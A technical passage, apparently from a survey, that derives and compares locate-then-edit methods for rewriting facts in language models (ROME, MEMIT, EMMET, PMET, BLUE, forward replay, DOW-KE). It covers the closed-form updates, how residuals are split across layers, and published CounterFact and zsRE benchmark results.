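Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(0,2)$, so the edit writes all of $r$. It moves the output for $(1,0)$, the direction of four of the five preserved keys, by 0.4 and the output for $(0,1)$ by 1.6. The plain formula $rk^T/(k^Tk)$, which ignores $C$, would also write all of $r$ but would move both outputs by 1. Summing the squared changes over the five keys gives a preservation error of 5 for the plain update and 3.2 for ROME's.

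That 3.2 is the lowest possible error for an exact edit, and it follows a simple rule:

$$\|\Delta_{\text{ROME}}K_0\|_F^2=\frac{\|r\|^2}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The Optimization stage determines the numerator. Doubling the target's distance from the current value quadruples the squared disturbance, which is a good reason to limit the norm of $\delta$. The denominator depends on the subject's key, not on the target. It is small when the key lies mostly in directions that are common in ordinary text.

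The formula for $\Delta$ also gives the side effect on any other subject. If the iPhone's key is $q$, its output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}\,q=r\,\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}q}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The iPhone therefore receives a fraction of the iPad's change that depends on how much their keys overlap after $C^{-1}$ has scaled down the directions most common among keys. This scaling helps when keys are similar only because all keys in the layer share some component, but not when two keys share something rare, as those of two Apple products might. The objective sums errors over all the preserved keys, so it gives the iPhone no special protection even if its key is among them.

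### An average key

The derivation treats $k$ as a single known vector, but the input to $W$ at "iPad" depends on the words that come before it. ROME and MEMIT therefore average this input over random prefixes $x_j$, the same kind that the search for the target uses:

$$k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

In this formula $s$ is the subject's name.

ROME's constraint holds exactly only for this average key, which the model may never produce in a real sentence. After prefix $j$ the key is $k_j$, and by the side-effect formula above, the matrix adds $k^TC^{-1}k_j/(k^TC^{-1}k)$ times $r$. These fractions average to exactly 1 over the prefixes used to compute the key, so if some of those contexts receive less than the full change, others receive more. In a context unlike any of the prefixes, the constraint does not determine the fraction.

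### Ordinary text in place of old facts

Nobody has a list of the facts that a model stores in a given layer or of their keys, but the formula can be used without $K_0$ itself. It needs only the matrix $C$, the sum of $kk^T$ over the preserved keys. Meng and colleagues assume that the keys of stored facts look like a random sample of the layer's inputs. If so, the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text is a good estimate of $C$, up to a scale factor. This factor cancels out of ROME's formula but matters in MEMIT's.

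To estimate $C$ for ROME, Meng and colleagues ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and collected the keys of every token, including words like "of" and "the" as well as names. The keys of facts arise at the last tokens of names, which are a minority of all tokens, so $C$ probably describes the matrix's processing of ordinary text better than it describes the other facts stored there. Protecting that processing is still valuable because the model needs it to handle common words, but it is a different aim from protecting stored facts, such as what the model knows about the iPhone.

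The ROME paper reports using a sample of 100,000 key vectors for the estimate, and the MEMIT paper reports the same number for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues, whose study of precomputation timed this step at 36 hours, instead count about 44 million vectors per edited layer. That is 440 vectors for each of the 100,000 samples, so the samples may have been passages of text rather than single vectors.

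Either number is more than the method needs. For $C$ to have an inverse, the sample must contain at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. (MEMIT needs one fewer, because the matrix it inverts also includes the edit's own key.) Gupta and colleagues found that edits got worse at this minimum. With twice the minimum, about 32,000 tokens for GPT-J, the scores nearly matched those of the full computation for batches of 1 to 1,024 edits. Llama 2's keys were so strongly correlated that MEMIT's matrix sometimes had no inverse in small batches, and the model needed about ten times the minimum to match the full computation reliably. That is still under 0.4% of the original tokens, and it shortens the wait before the first edit from hours to minutes. The tests covered only editing scores, so it is not yet known whether the smaller sample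 protects a model's general abilities equally well.

### MEMIT's least-squares update

MEMIT's objective has no constraint, so it is enough to set its derivative to zero. With $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the residuals of the whole batch, this gives

$$\Delta C_0+(\Delta K_1-R)K_1^{T}=0$$

where $C_0$ is the key covariance with its weight $\lambda$ already included. Collecting the terms in $\Delta$ leads to

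$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}=RK_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They take the least-squares equations for the old and new facts together and subtract the equations for the old facts alone, which cancels every term that depends on the unknown old values.

In the two-dimensional example, take $C_0=C$ and a single edit. Then

$$C_0+kk^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.22&0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

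Applied to the subject's key, this adds $(0,\,1.11)$ where the residual was $(0,2)$. MEMIT has written 5/9 of it. The numbers in the second row are 5/9 of ROME's 0.4 and 1.6, which is no coincidence. Let

$$s=k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$$

Multiplying $C_0^{-1}k$ by $C_0+kk^T$ gives $k+sk=(1+s)k$, and it follows that $(C_0+kk^T)^{-1}k=C_0^{-1}k/(1+s)$. For one edit, MEMIT's formula therefore becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}=\frac{r\,k^{T}C_0^{-1}}{1+s}=\frac{s}{1+s}\,\Delta_{\text{ROME}}$$

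So a single MEMIT edit to one matrix is a ROME edit at reduced strength. It points in the same direction and affects other subjects in the same proportions. In the example, $s=1.25$, so the written share is $1.25/2.25 = 5/9$, or about 0.56. Doubling $C_0$ halves $s$ to 0.625 and lowers the share to about 0.38.

| Update | Second row of $\Delta$ | Share of $r$ written | Preservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
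| Plain formula, ignoring $C$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| ROME | (0.4, 1.6) | 1 | 3.2 |
| MEMIT, $C_0=C$ | (0.22, 0.89) | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| MEMIT, $C_0=2C$ | (0.15, 0.62) | 0.38 | 0.47 |

(The last column counts each of the five preserved keys once in every row.)

The share never reaches 1, however rare the key, because the errors are squared. Missing the target by a tiny amount adds almost nothing to the squared target error but noticeably reduces the disturbance. In the example, MEMIT with $C_0=C$ misses the target by a squared error of 0.79 and lowers the preservation error from 3.2 to 0.99.

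For a real model, the share depends on $\lambda$. Meng and colleagues define

$$C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[kk^{T}\big]$$

with an average over the sample instead of a sum, so it makes no difference to the weight how many tokens they collected. The matrix is what one would get from $\lambda$ typical keys. Their setting for GPT-J, $\lambda=15{,}000$, therefore gives all the old knowledge in the layer the weight of 15,000 ordinary tokens, against one for each new fact.

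This allows a rough estimate of $s$. Averaged over ordinary keys, $k^T\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]^{-1}k$ equals the number of entries in a key, whatever the model. For GPT-J, this gives an average $s$ of 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1, and a written share of about one half. The subjects of edits differ from ordinary tokens because names are rarer than most words, which should raise $s$, but averaging the key over prefixes lowers it. The estimate mainly shows that $\lambda=15{,}000$ is large enough to hold back a substantial part of an edit. MEMIT edits several layers in turn, so other layers can make up the shortfall.

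### From one edit to a batch

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. ROME's update $\Delta_{\text{ROME}}$ is a column vector times a row vector, so each of its columns is a multiple of $r$ and its rank is one. For any key, the edit can therefore shift the matrix's output only by a multiple of $r$, which points from the iPad's old value to its target.

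A batch update can move outputs in many directions. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which deals with edits to long passages, writes the update as a sum with one rank-one term per key:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i}r_i\,k_i^{T}A,\qquad A=\Big(C_0+\sum_i k_ik_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

Each term adds at most one to the rank, so a batch of 100 edits produces an update of rank at most 100. The rank is lower when some of the keys or residuals are linearly dependent. The rank also can't exceed the output dimension, which is 4,096 in GPT-J, so the terms of a 10,000-edit batch have to share output directions.

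Because $A$ contains every key in the batch, the joint solution accounts for overlap between keys, which a sum of separate ROME edits would not. If the batch changes the makers of both the iPad and the iPhone, adding two separate ROME updates would push each output past its target, since each subject would also pick up part of the other's change.

Two edits that share a subject also share a key, so their terms merge into one with the residual $r_1+r_2$. The matrix then writes $2s/(1+2s)$ of the average of the two residuals, which is 71% when $s=1.25$.

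Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT on a single layer to measure how many edits one matrix can take. It worked for batches of up to 256 edits in Llama 2, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, editing several layers gave better results in the two GPT models. They note that GPT-J is easier to edit than the other models, so editing methods look better when benchmarked on it.

### EMMET, and whether exactness matters

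Nothing about an exact constraint limits it to one fact. Gupta and colleagues gave each edit in a batch its own vector of multipliers and solved the same problem as ROME:

$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}}=R\,(K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}$$

Gupta and colleagues call the method EMMET, for Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer. For a single edit, its formula is the same as ROME's. For multiple edits, it requires the inverse of $D=K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1$, a square matrix with one row per edit. $D$ is invertible only if the keys are linearly independent, which rules out editing two facts about the iPad together, since they share a key. If the keys are merely similar, $D$ is invertible, but small rounding errors in it cause large errors in the update. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by adding $\alpha=0.1$ to every diagonal entry of $D$.

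EMMET let them compare the two constraints without spreading the change over several layers, as MEMIT normally does. The results don't support their suspicion that MEMIT's approximate memorization was one reason edited models lose general abilities, and that exact edits would do less harm. On 1,000 single edits to one layer of GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT both scored 92.34. In batches of up to 10,000, EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically on CounterFact, and the results on zsRE were similar. Batches of 256 edits with either method also damaged Llama 2 to a similar degree on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases.

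In single edits on Llama 2, MEMIT had lower generalization than ROME (91.7% against 96.7%) but higher specificity (82.8% against 80.8%), as one would expect from a ROME edit at reduced strength. But in GPT-J, the new object led the old one by 99.8 percentage points on average under both methods, so whatever share of the residual MEMIT left unwritten made no visible difference there.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the averaged key explains the similarity. If that key only approximates what the model will compute in a given sentence, matching the target exactly at that key has little benefit.

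Algebra offers a second explanation, at least for the batches. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use an identity for matrix inverses, the Woodbury formula, to show that MEMIT's update turns into EMMET's as the weight on the new edits grows without limit. The same identity applies to the stabilised version of EMMET:

$$R\,(K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}K_1+\alpha I)^{-1}K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}=RK_1^{T}\,(\alpha C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

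The right-hand side is MEMIT's formula with $\alpha C_0$ in place of $C_0$. With $\alpha=0.1$, EMMET is therefore MEMIT with one tenth of the preservation weight, and it no longer imposes an exact constraint.

This fits another observation by Gupta and colleagues, who varied the preservation weight for both methods and found that both reached the same peak score, EMMET at a higher weight than MEMIT. They attributed the higher weight to EMMET's stricter constraint, which would need more preservation to balance it. But if the constraint were exact, the weight would have no effect, because any factor on $C_0$ cancels out of EMMET's formula. The weight can only have an effect through $\alpha$, and by the identity, EMMET should reach the same peak at ten times MEMIT's weight. The close match in large batches is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that exactness makes no difference. Single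 edits are a fairer test, and the differences between the methods were small there.

### Choosing λ

In MEMIT, $\lambda$ sets the balance between storing new facts and preserving old ones. When Meng and colleagues varied it on GPT-J, higher values steadily raised specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization. The combined score peaked near $\lambda = 10{,}000$, close to the 15,000 they used. For GPT-NeoX they chose 20,000.

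The best value differs from model to model. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, tuned $\lambda$ for Llama 3 by writing batches of 1,024 facts into a single early layer:

| $\lambda$ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.6% | 89.8% | 53.0% | 73.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 53.0% | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 73.2% | 86.5 |
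| 100,000 | 88.0% | 81.7% | 80.2% | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6% | 39.8% | 87.1% | 50.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2% | 31.2% | 87.6% | 40.7 |

They also list results for $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$, but those rows are probably a copying error because every digit matches their results for single edits with MEMIT and ROME.

In the table, raising $\lambda$ from 50,000 upwards lowers efficacy and raises specificity, as expected. By the share formula, a single edit would write half of the residual for a subject with $s=1$ at $\lambda=50{,}000$, but only about 5% at a million. Below 50,000, less preservation made everything worse, including recall of the new facts. This is probably because fitting 1,024 targets almost perfectly takes weight changes so large that the layer stops working properly, which hurts the edits too. The edited model's text was also more repetitive at these settings.

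Yoon and colleagues tuned EMMET on the same task, and their best setting reached 94.1% efficacy, 90.1% generalization and 53.5% specificity. These scores are nearly identical to MEMIT's when $\lambda$ is small, as the algebra of Liu and colleagues predicts. They set the constant they varied to zero, so it must be the stabiliser $\alpha$, since a preservation weight of zero would remove $C_0$ from the problem. If so, this was an exact batch edit, and it scored 74.2, compared with 86.5 for the best least-squares edit. For single edits on the same model, ROME scored 94.15 and MEMIT scored 94.10. Exactness therefore seems to lower the score when a thousand facts are edited together but not when only one is, at least in one layer of Llama 3. However, numerical errors may have affected the whole sweep, because raising the constant to 0.01 lowered EMMET's efficacy to 70.6% without improving specificity,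 which the formula doesn't explain.

### The original benchmark results

ROME and MEMIT became known for their results on CounterFact, and researchers still compare later methods with those results. In single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME had a combined score of 89.2 and a specificity of 75.4%, less than three points below the unedited model's 78.1%. ROME's rivals each did poorly on either paraphrases or specificity. Fine-tuning with a cap on the change to each weight kept specificity at 70.3%, but the model gave the new answer for only 48.7% of paraphrases. MEND did better on paraphrases, at 65.4%, but its specificity fell to 37.9%.

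Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with the capped fine-tuning, for 50 facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. They also rated it as somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic measure of repetition had not detected.

MEMIT's main test was to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J:

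| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 619.9 |

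Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, and it drops when the model repeats itself. Fine-tuning came second on the combined score, but its fluency of 293.9 means the model could no longer write normal text. MEND's specificity looks so good because MEND left the model practically unchanged. ROME's three results of about 50% are what choosing at random between the old and the new object would give.

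Meng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on true facts. They wrote the winners of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. In another trial, they added the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%.

The gap between 85.8 and 50.3 is weak evidence about the two kinds of constraint, because MEMIT wrote its facts in one batch while ROME made 10,000 updates in a row. ROME did well up to about 10 edits and began to decline at 32. With few edits, it generalized better than MEMIT and was slightly less specific, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint. Its collapse at larger numbers has more to do with the repeated updates than with the constraint. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT, whose constraint is soft, also failed within about 2,000 edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it made them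 one at a time, while batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

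## How much of the change survives when it is spread over several layers?

MEMIT searches for one target per fact, at the last edited layer, and then changes several matrices to reach it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the edited matrices produce only about two thirds of the intended change. Most of the edits still work, so the shortfall isn't obviously a fault.

### MEMIT's loop over the edited layers

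In GPT-J the edited layers are 3 to 8, so the Optimization stage finds a target $z$ for the hidden state after layer 8. The algorithm by Meng and colleagues then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer $l$ it takes these steps for the whole batch:

1. Run the prompts through the model with all the weight changes made so far, and record each subject's current hidden state at layer 8.
2. Record each subject's key at layer $l$, averaged over random prefixes.
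3. Subtract the current hidden state from the target, and divide the result by the number of layers left to edit, counting this one.
4. Put the keys and these shares into the least-squares formula, together with the key covariance of layer $l$, and add the resulting $\Delta$ to $W$.
5. Move up one layer.

The share for layer $l$ is therefore

$$r^{l}=\frac{z-h^{L}}{L-l+1}$$

where $L$ is the last edited layer and $h^{L}$ is the hidden state from step 1. Layer 3 gets one sixth of the residual, layer 4 gets one fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which gets everything still missing. If every step worked perfectly, each layer would contribute one sixth of the original residual, and the hidden state at layer 8 would end exactly on the target.

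The loop repeats the first two steps because a change to layer 3 affects everything above it. The hidden state that enters layer 4 is different, so the iPad's key there is different too, and an update computed from the old key would not match it. Measuring the residual again also lets later layers make up for a shortfall in earlier ones, except in layer 8, because no layer after it is edited.

### Why spread the change at all?

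Meng and colleagues spread the change over several layers for two reasons. Causal tracing pointed to a group of MLPs, each of which adds its own part to the residual stream, so it seemed natural to write new facts in the same way. Zhu and colleagues had also found in earlier work that models stay more robust when changes to their weights are small.

In ROME's formula, the disturbance to the preserved keys grows with the square of the residual, so a layer that writes one sixth of the change causes one thirty-sixth of the disturbance. Six such layers together cause one sixth of the disturbance that a single layer writing the whole change would, if the subject's key is equally distinctive in all of them.

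This overstates the benefit for closely related subjects, because the changes add up again in the residual stream. Suppose the iPhone picks up 30% of whatever each of the six layers writes for the iPad. Each layer then shifts the iPhone by 30% of one sixth of the full change, and by layer 8 these shifts total 30% of the full change, the same as if one layer had made the whole change. Spreading helps most with subjects whose overlap with the iPad varies from layer to layer, since some of those shifts cancel out.

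Meng and colleagues tested the choice of layers by running MEMIT on GPT-J with five different sets, four from the region that tracing had highlighted and one from the late layers. Using more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while editing the late layers gave much worse results. Editing attention matrices instead of MLPs also gave much worse results, in both early and late layers. They took these results as support for choosing layers by tracing. However, the comparison included only one late set, so it shows that location matters for MEMIT but not that tracing finds the best location.

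Editing several layers also helps in newer models. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 in one batch. When they edited five layers, the model gave the new answer to 94.3% of the original prompts and 48.0% of the paraphrases. When they edited only the last of those layers, the figures fell to 59.7% and 21.0%.

### PMET's larger shares

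PMET follows the same loop but divides the residual by the square root of the number of layers left:

$$r^{l}=\frac{z-h^{L}}{\sqrt{L-l+1}}$$

Here $z$ and $h^L$ are the target and current MLP outputs in PMET. In GPT-J, layer 3 gets 41% of the residual instead of 17%. If each layer wrote its whole share, layers 3 and 4 would together write two thirds of the original residual, and only 2% would remain for layer 8.

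Li and colleagues chose the square root because they thought dividing the change evenly among the layers lost information. They compared the two rules using PMET's targets. At 1,000 edits, the square root raised generalization from 86.7% to 96.1% and lowered specificity from 82.2% to 80.1%. At 5,623 edits, generalization rose from 82.2% to 94.5% and specificity fell from 79.4% to 74.2%. The square root also made the weight changes considerably larger.

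### Two conditions for reaching the target

As Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *DOW-KE* (2026), MEMIT's loop ends exactly on the target only if each layer writes its full share, so that $\Delta k=r^{l}$, and that share reaches the last edited layer unchanged, without interference from other edits in the batch.

MEMIT's least-squares formula already breaks the first condition, because it always holds back part of the change to protect old outputs. The division among layers makes up for this more slowly than one might expect. Suppose that every layer writes exactly half of its share and that nothing goes wrong on the way up. With $n$ edited layers, the fraction of the residual still missing at the end is

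$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{2j}\right)$$

If each layer writes half of its share, the part of the change left unwritten is 50% with one layer, 37.5% with two, 31% with three, 27% with four and 25% with five. These figures are calculated, not measured. Each extra layer helps less because its share is smaller. With five layers, the lowest one gets a fifth of the residual and writes half of that. Getting the unwritten part below 10% would take 32 edited layers, which is every layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

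Under the same assumptions, dividing the residual by the square root of the number of layers left to edit, as PMET does, would leave 13% of the original residual after five layers. Giving each layer the whole remaining residual would leave 3%.

The second condition fails because the attention modules and MLPs in layers 5 to 8 read the altered residual stream and produce different outputs. The stream is a sum, so the vector that layer 4 added is still part of it at layer 8, but so are all these later changes, which can be larger than the vector itself.

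### The measured gap

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in AlphaEdit, which uses MEMIT's loop with a stricter safeguard for old knowledge. They edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 with facts from CounterFact. At the end, the distance between the hidden state and its target was still about 33% of what it had been at the start. The layers wrote only about half of their shares. What they wrote also turned away from its intended direction on the way up, with the cosine falling by a factor of roughly 0.73 per layer. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

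They then varied the number of edited layers, starting with layer 8 alone and adding lower ones. The gap shrank with each addition but never disappeared.

Liu and colleagues found much the same for MEMIT on the same model, using 2,000 facts. The table shows how much of the original residual remained after each layer, next to the two calculations above.

| Residual left after editing | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
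|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated: both conditions hold | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Calculated: layers write half, no loss on the way | 90% | 79% | 66% | 49% | 25% |
| Measured: MEMIT | 96% | 91% | 83% | 69% | 36% |
| Measured: MEMIT without the division | 119% | 90% | 74% | 56% | 23% |

Editing layer 8 alone left 55% of the residual. In that case, none of the change can be lost on the way up through the layers, so layer 8 wrote roughly 45% of its share. If all five layers wrote 45% of their shares and nothing else went wrong, 29% of the residual would remain. The measured figure is 36%, so incomplete writing seems to explain most of what remains, and losses on the way up explain the rest.

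The lower layers, 4 and 5, together remove only 9% of the residual, although the even division is meant to have them remove 40%. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between what each layer wrote and the resulting change at layer 8. The cosine was 0.34 for layer 4, 0.41 for layer 5, 0.54 for layer 6 and 0.72 for layer 7, close to the pattern in AlphaEdit. At a cosine of 0.34, the part of the vector perpendicular to the target direction is almost three times as long as the part along it.

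A little geometry shows why no division rule could get much more out of layer 4. Let $r$ be the remaining residual, $d$ the vector that arrives at layer 8, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

$$\|r-d\|^2=\|r\|^2-2\,\|r\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta+\|d\|^2$$

The remaining residual is smallest when the step $d$ has length $\|r\|\cos\theta$, which leaves $\|r\|\sin\theta$. With a cosine of 0.34, even a step of this ideal length leaves 94% of the residual, and MEMIT leaves 96%. A step more than twice the ideal length moves the hidden state further from its target. When Liu and colleagues dropped the division and gave layer 4 the entire residual, the hidden state ended up 19% further from its target than before the edit. The later layers then reduced the distance enough that the final gap was smaller than MEMIT's.

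### Does a larger update help?

Chen and colleagues multiplied AlphaEdit's finished weight changes by various factors. The combined score peaked at 86.89 with a factor of 0.9, which makes the update slightly smaller than the one AlphaEdit had calculated. Larger factors, which might be expected to make up for the missing third of the change, raised efficacy and generalization but lowered specificity, as PMET's larger shares had done.

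This result weakens the idea that the gap is simply an error to correct. On CounterFact's usual measure, an edit succeeds if the model gives "Honda" a higher probability than "Apple". The Optimization stage goes well past that point, so part of the change can be lost without the edit failing. Chen and colleagues describe the overshoot as a safety margin that compensates for the loss. But the margin is a guess, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit never check the edited model's answer while setting the strength of the update. As a result, some facts get too small a change and others get a larger one than they need.

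Scaling every layer's update by the same factor also can't correct the direction of the resulting change. If that change is partly perpendicular to the target, scaling it up enlarges the perpendicular part too, along with the edit's effect on every other subject. To do better, a method has to change the direction of what each layer writes as well as its size.

### BLUE: a separate target for each of two layers

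The most direct remedy is to search for a new target at every layer instead of passing one down, but this multiplies the computation in the Optimization stage, which is already the slow part. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, called BLUE (Boundary Layer Update). It edits only the first and last of the usual layers and runs a separate search for each.

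Part of their case against dividing the residual is weaker than it looks. They inserted each layer's share into the MLP output, one layer at a time, and measured how much more likely the new object became. The last layer's share raised its probability by nearly 100 percentage points, while the first layer's raised it by less than 10 in all three models they tested. But the last layer's share in this test was the whole change, while the first layer's was only a fifth or a sixth of it, and MEMIT was not designed to apply that share alone. Their comparison of the vectors' directions is fairer, and it agrees with the later studies. The earlier a layer is, the less the vector it receives resembles the one that a search at that layer would find.

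Their evidence that two layers are enough is more convincing. They searched for a target at the first edited layer, updated that layer, then moved to the next and searched again, stopping each search when the loss fell below 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps each search needed.

| Model | 1st layer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
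| GPT-J | 10.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | – |

By the third layer, almost none of the change remained to be made. This experiment used neighbouring layers, whereas BLUE uses the first and last layers of the range. Li and colleagues chose the first layer because dividing the change harms it most, and kept the last because existing methods already search there. In a further test on Llama 3, they compared pairs of layers over 30 batches of 100 edits, and layers 4 and 8 gave the best results for all four methods they tried.

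BLUE improved results by an average of 35.59% across four methods, three models and two datasets. In each test, Li and colleagues made 2,000 edits in 20 successive batches of 100. Most of this improvement came from cases where the original method had broken down under repeated updates. MEMIT improved by 130% on Llama 3, but AlphaEdit, which was already working well, improved by 2.5% on Llama 3, 4% on GPT-2 XL and 0.03% on GPT-J.

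When 10,000 edits are made in a single batch, which rules out any effect of repeated updates, BLUE seems to make edits stronger rather than more precise. With MEMIT on GPT-J, it raised generalization from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered specificity by almost as much, from 74.1% to 64.9%. On Llama 3, the gain in generalization (74.1% to 93.8%) was much larger than the loss in specificity (84.2% to 79.3%).

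Papers also disagree about how much computing time BLUE needs. Li and colleagues found that it usually took less time than the original methods, while Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues object that it doubles the computation needed to find targets. Batch size probably explains the disagreement. Li and colleagues timed single edits, where each layer needs a large matrix calculation for just one fact, and BLUE avoids three of the five calculations in Llama 3. In a batch of 10,000, all the facts share those calculations, and the searches for targets take up most of the time. Even then, the second search may be shorter than the first because the first update has already made much of the change.

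### Forward replay: one target, carried upwards

Separate searches at layers 4 and 8 may also find vectors that don't fit together, because many different vectors make a model answer "Honda". Liu and colleagues avoid this with forward propagation edit (FE), which reverses the direction in which the target spreads.

FE runs a single search, at the first edited layer. It then inserts the resulting vector into the unedited model, runs the following layers, and records the hidden state at the subject's last token after each one. These states become the targets for those layers. The targets are consistent with one another because each is exactly what the model computes from the one before. Replaying four layers adds almost no time, so FE takes about as long as MEMIT.

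On Llama 3, this nearly closed the gap. The residual at layer 8 fell to 37% after the update to layer 4, then to 15%, 8%, 5% and finally 3%. The results for 2,000 edits in one batch improved as well:

| Method | New answer given, original prompt | New answer given, paraphrase | Same top prediction as before on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 only | 59.7% | 21.0% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 94.3% | 48.0% | 77.5% |
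| BLUE | 96.9% | 60.1% | 81.0% |
| FE | 99.8% | 61.0% | 82.7% |

FE wrote the facts more reliably than MEMIT and changed fewer unrelated predictions. The difference in unrelated predictions was larger on zsRE, where the top prediction stayed the same for 75.6% of unrelated prompts with FE and 45.3% with MEMIT. FE's advantage over BLUE is less consistent. On GPT-J, BLUE got 69.2% of CounterFact paraphrases right and FE got 65.7%.

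Chen and colleagues argue that FE doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that each layer writes only part of its target. They measured the fraction written and found that it stays near one half whether the targets come from FE or from the usual division. They conclude that the incomplete writing comes from the closed-form update itself, so better targets can't fix it.

The measurement is compatible with FE's success, though, because layers that write only half of the intended change can still reach the target if their updates point in the right direction. FE gives every layer its own target and does not divide the residual, so each update is meant to close the whole remaining gap. If each one closes half of it, 3% is left after five layers, which is what Liu and colleagues measured. Dropping the division from MEMIT's loop left 23%, so FE's better directions must account for much of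 the improvement.

More seriously, FE puts most of the change into the lowest layer, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A small gap in one batch also doesn't guarantee good results over many batches. When Chen and colleagues ran FE on 20 successive batches of 100 edits, its combined score on GPT-J was 80.7, compared with 89.2 for AlphaEdit. On Llama 3 the two were about equal.

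### DOW-KE: learning what each layer writes

Other methods drop the intermediate target and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the edited model gives the new answer. Each step runs the model with the current weight changes in place, so the loss reflects all the effects of those changes as they pass through the layers.

DOW-KE stays closest to the original design. Chen and colleagues noticed that MEMIT's update is a product of two matrices:

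$$\Delta=R\,B,\qquad B=K_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

$B$ depends only on the keys and the key covariance, and it determines how strongly the update responds to each input. $R$ holds the residuals, which determine what the update writes. The target enters only through $R$. DOW-KE therefore keeps a version of $B$ and replaces $R$ with a matrix $A^{l}$ for each edited layer. It learns these matrices jointly by gradient descent, using a loss with the same two terms as ROME's.

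This keeps the search small. For a batch of 100 facts in Llama 3, each $A^{l}$ has about 410,000 entries, compared with 59 million in the weight matrix. It also keeps each edit tied to its subject, because the gradient can't change which inputs the update responds to. Two projections, one on the keys and one on the outputs, also keep the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Because the projections are part of the model during the search, the optimization can compensate for their effects.

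With free access to the final answer, the optimizer could now make "Honda" more likely by changing what the model computes at words before "iPad", which carry no information about the subject. DOW-KE blocks the part of the gradient that would cause this. In tests on Llama 3, this rule raised generalization by about one point and lowered specificity by 1.4, so Chen and colleagues defend it on principle rather than for its effect on the score.

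The cleanest test of the main idea compares direct optimization with AlphaEdit under the same rule for protecting old knowledge. Chen and colleagues scaled the learned update so that the two methods had nearly equal specificity, at 77.9% and 77.6%. Generalization was 95.6% with direct optimization and 90.1% with AlphaEdit. Unlike the scaling experiment, this result shows a better trade-off between specificity and generalization. Including the projections in the search raised specificity by a further 2.4 points, with similar efficacy and generalization.

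In the full comparison, each method made 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 84.6 |
| FE | 98.4% | 94.9% | 68.4% | 85.0 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9% | 97.3% | 75.2% | 89.3 |
| DOW-KE | 99.9% | 96.6% | 78.9% | 90.8 |

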